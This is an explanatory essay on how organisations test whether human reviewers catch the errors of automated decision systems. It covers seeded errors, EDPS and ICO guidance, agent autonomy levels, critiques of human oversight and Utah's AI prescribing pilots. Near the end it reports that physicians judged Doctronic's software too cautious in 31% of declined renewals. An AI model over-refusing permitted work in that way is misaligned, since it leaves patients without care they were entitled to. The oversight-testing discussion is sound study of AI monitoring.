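Suppose the office seeds 30 errors over a month and reviewers catch 24, or 80%. Because 30 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With 20 real errors a day, reviewers would let through between about two and seven wrong suspensions daily. If reviewers caught 120 of 150 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%.

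Thirty cases shared among four reviewers are too few to judge any one reviewer. A reviewer who caught six of the eight errors in her cases could have a true catch rate from about 41% to 93%. The office could still learn a lot about the overall process, and reviewing the 30 cases would take only 108 minutes a month.

The office should report results for each kind of error, because the total can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers might catch all 16 cases in which the software confused two people with the same name, but only eight of the 14 in which it misread wages. The office should also seed some correct suspensions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

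Seeding can also change the performance the office is trying to measure. At a 5% error rate, reviewers see about 400 real errors a month, so another 30 make little difference. At 0.1%, they would see only eight, and seeding would raise the total to 38. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the result would overstate how well reviewers did in months without seeding. The office could avoid this by seeding cases every month, which might also keep reviewers more alert.

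### Seeding without harming anyone

A seeded suspension must never stop a real payment, even if the reviewer approves it. The office could invent claimants who have no payment account, and set the payment system to reject any approval for them. Reviewers shouldn't be able to see which cases the system will reject.

A conscientious reviewer might telephone the claimant or her employer about the discrepancy in a seeded file. If the contact details belonged to a real person, the reviewer could frighten her with questions about a problem that doesn't exist. The details should therefore lead to the people running the test.

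Seeding is too dangerous in some workplaces. A false drug order on a hospital ward could reach a patient or delay someone else's treatment, so the hospital should use a simulation instead. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends regular "anomaly injections" only where they would not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance.

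The office should tell reviewers that it seeds cases, but not which ones, and give them the result soon after each decision. Managers should first use the results to look for problems with the screen, training or workload. Missing two errors out of eight is weak evidence, so punishing a reviewer for it would be unfair and might lead her to reject anything doubtful.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests a more deceptive test called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether she abandons a correct judgement under pressure. But it could also teach her to distrust genuine information from colleagues, so an organisation should use the test sparingly and explain it to her immediately afterwards.

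### Checking real decisions

Seeded cases cover only the errors that someone thought to include. To find other errors, the office can ask an experienced colleague to decide a sample of real cases again without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

The quickest check is to review rejected cases. The colleague should agree with all 12 rejections at the first office but, on average, with fewer than one at the second, so reviewing a single day's rejections would probably expose the problem.

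Approved cases take longer to test, because most are correct at both offices. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs, which would be about 39 approvals a day. Over ten days, the colleague would expect to find about eight wrong suspensions at the first office and 19 at the second. She needs more than 3.6 minutes per case and some new evidence, such as a call to the employer, because otherwise she may repeat the original mistake.

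The office could also time careful colleagues on a range of files, then count how many approvals were too fast for the reviewer to have read the evidence. It should not make reading time a target, since reviewers could meet it by leaving files open.

Later outcomes show what happened to real people, but they arrive slowly and are incomplete. If eight wrong suspensions get through each working day and 10% of those claimants appeal, the office will hear from 16 of the 160 people affected in a month. A low number of successful appeals may mean only that few people appealed. The office could learn more by contacting a random sample of suspended claimants and checking their circumstances.

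### What the EDPS checklist adds

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and does not offer it as a formal test of legal compliance. Many of its items concern the reviewer's working conditions:

- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during oversight work
- breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions
- rotation between tasks, so that approving doesn't become a habit
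- independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights
- authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

The checklist also recommends that organisations look for the underlying causes of failures rather than someone to blame, and that they reconsider their oversight whenever the system changes. It advises reporting both the error-detection rate and the override rate to management. Managers who saw only the override rate would miss the difference between the two offices above.

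Most items on the checklist leave the organisation to choose the specific number. For example, the checklist calls for a workload limit but does not suggest one. An office could satisfy this item with a limit of 200 cases a shift, even though that would leave each reviewer less than two minutes per case. The office should base the limit on how long its files take to read.

The EDPS warns that oversight is not a "silver bullet". A system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should be fixed before it goes into use.

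### When token approval means more autonomy

An organisation may believe it supervises a system closely when its reviewers approve everything automatically. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes classifying AI agents by what happens in practice. It sets out five levels of autonomy, from T0, where the software can only suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time.

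The important boundary for sign-off is between T2 and T3. At T2, a person approves every material action. For example, a loan agent might collect an applicant's records but wait for approval before each change to the bank's system. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or detects a specified hazard.

Under the proposal, a bank's system counts as T3, not T2, if the logs show that staff consistently approve by reflex, even if the software displays an approval button. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject proposals, and how many deliberately wrong proposals they catch.

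This would give the bank a reason to test its reviewers, because a failed test would change the official description of its system. However, the draft gives no threshold for "reflexive" approval. Whether reviewers catch wrong proposals is better evidence than their edit and rejection rates, which have the same weakness as any override rate.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that removing the person can sometimes be safer. A T4 system that reliably stops in a safe state may do less harm than a T3 system that depends on an inattentive human.

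### Equal effort to accept and reject

Reviewers are more likely to approve a proposal if rejecting it takes more work than approving it. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends cases for immigration action. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in August 2025, challenges how this tool and another use migrants' personal data.

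According to an ICO document, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, which staff may accept or reject, and that it sets no targets for either. That answers a concern about quotas, but staff under time pressure would still find it quicker to accept. The extra work of rejecting a recommendation may not have changed any decisions. A test could settle this by requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting, then checking whether reviewers catch more errors.

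Reasons for rejections help developers find faults, and the ICO advises organisations to log them. But if the benefits office asked for a one-minute note on each of its 400 daily decisions, this would take more than a quarter of its reviewers' time. It could instead ask reviewers to select the document they based each decision on, whether they approve or reject. At ten seconds each, that would take 67 minutes a day in total.

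The screen should also show evidence that the software did not use. Otherwise, the reviewer's reason for each approval may just repeat the software's.

### Caseloads, skills and the right to object

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each file can handle 60 a day. Limiting the workload to that number protects claimants only if the office keeps paying them while their files wait.

Reviewers also need to keep the skills that let them disagree with the software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that overseers need. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotation, training to recognise fatigue and regular practice. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from students and programmers, so it doesn't show how fast a benefits reviewer would lose her skills. The office could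 find out by occasionally giving reviewers a file without the software's recommendation, as the EDPS also suggests.

A reviewer needs a "reject" button and protection from her manager when she uses it. If she finds five misread double wage payments in one morning, she should be able to pause every suspension based on wages while someone investigates, without losing a bonus for missing her target. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions. The office could base part of its appraisals on how well reviewers explain their decisions in difficult cases, whether they approved or rejected them.

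After any repair, the office should repeat the seeded test with similar errors. A rise from 24 to 27 errors caught out of 30 could easily be due to chance. The office would need about 80 seeded errors before the repair and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even a well-designed repair may fail, so the organisation may have to consider whether to use the software at all. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of the three approaches.

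He also objects that when agencies promise human review, a flawed algorithm seems safe, and front-line staff get the blame when it fails. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on an algorithm that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the algorithm's scores, partly because the judge in that case would have given the same sentence without them. But there is no reason to use the scores unless they can change a sentence, and if they can, the court's assurance doesn't protect the defendant.

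He proposes that an agency justify the algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement.

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

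Where the table says "mainly" humans, the agency could use the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research showed a benefit. At the benefits office, an exact match with a reliable death register might go in the bottom-left box, while a dispute about irregular wages would go on the right.

If the algorithm needs human oversight, the agency would first test whether people can oversee it, starting with members of the public and then practitioners. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

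Some evidence suggests that oversight can work. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, and says governments should not simply remove it. He thought having people decide before seeing the algorithm's answer was promising, but later experiments with physicians found no clear benefit.

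Public approval can also become a rubber stamp. A council that receives a 200-page technical report two days before a vote has too little time to judge it, like a reviewer with 50 cases and one minute. The council would need independent advice and the power to refuse. Green's requirement to test oversight before use is easier to defend, because an agency that can't show its reviewers catch errors has little basis for telling the public that they do.

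### Doubts at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board

Financial regulators object, more practically, that people can't keep up with AI agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discusses agents that trade and make purchases. Computer Weekly quotes Breeden as saying that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important to keep overall accountability.

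Members of an industry group that advises the Bank of England had similar doubts. They suggested making more use of simulated crises, in which a firm sees how its system responds to unexpected data, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The minutes do not represent the Bank's policy.

These arguments are strong for an agent that makes thousands of trades an hour, but weaker for a benefit suspension, because the office can keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. Accountability also doesn't replace review, because holding a named executive responsible for a wrong suspension afterwards doesn't stop the claimant from missing her rent.

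The Financial Stability Board's report does not reject sign-off. It suggests approving every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, with health insurance claims as an example, and requiring human approval for agents' payments above a certain value. It also advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve without changes. For other uses, it lists alternatives that the benefits office could adapt:

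- Software could monitor the decisions and alert a person to unusual ones, though it might miss the same errors as the first system.
- A person could intervene only when the software reports low confidence, which would not help when it is confidently wrong.
- Managers could set firm limits, such as no automatic suspension for families with children, and leave the software to act within them.
- A "kill switch" could stop all suspensions after a fault, but only once someone had noticed it.
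- Claimants could appeal, which would help those who knew how.

None of these would give each claimant a human decision before she lost money. They suit decisions that the office can quickly reverse, or that would do more harm if delayed for human review.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual move away from sign-off. Besides the Nolla acne pilot, the state has allowed software from Doctronic and Legion to renew existing prescriptions. All three pilots start with advance review of every case, then move to review after the fact, and then to sampling.

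The Utah Department of Commerce has set numerical conditions for relaxing physician review of Legion's software, which renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. Physicians review the first 250 decisions in advance. If they agree with more than 98% of them, they review the next 1,000 afterwards. If they agree with more than 99% of those, review moves to monthly random sampling.

These figures are less reassuring than they seem. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases and still have a true disagreement rate of about 4%. Rare harm is harder to rule out, because even if none of 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. For the 100 patients in Nolla's first stage, it could be as high as 3%.

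Doctronic's agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. Before launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

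Only the disagreements went to a second physician, so this check could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of approved renewals to a second physician who didn't know the first one's answer. The original sample was small, and the figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

Physicians also thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the adjusted software might also approve prescriptions that the original would have stopped. The state should require a new round of advance review for the adjusted version.

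In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state won't be able to give that reason once the pilot reaches its second stage. According to its letter, a clinician will then review prescriptions soon after the software issues them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10%.

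As a further safeguard, Utah's agreement with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots.

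The case for ending prior approval is stronger for prescription renewals than for benefit suspensions. A patient waiting for a physician's approval may run out of medicine, while a claimant keeps her income until a suspension is approved. Utah could make the change safer by planting wrong renewals in the first stage and requiring physicians to catch most of them. High agreement between physicians and the software would then be better evidence that the software is good.

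Utah also needs a way to return to prior approval. Suppose a company renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and checks 100 at random. If its error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise only from one to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The company should therefore resume prior approval whenever it significantly changes the software, without waiting to find a problem in the sample.
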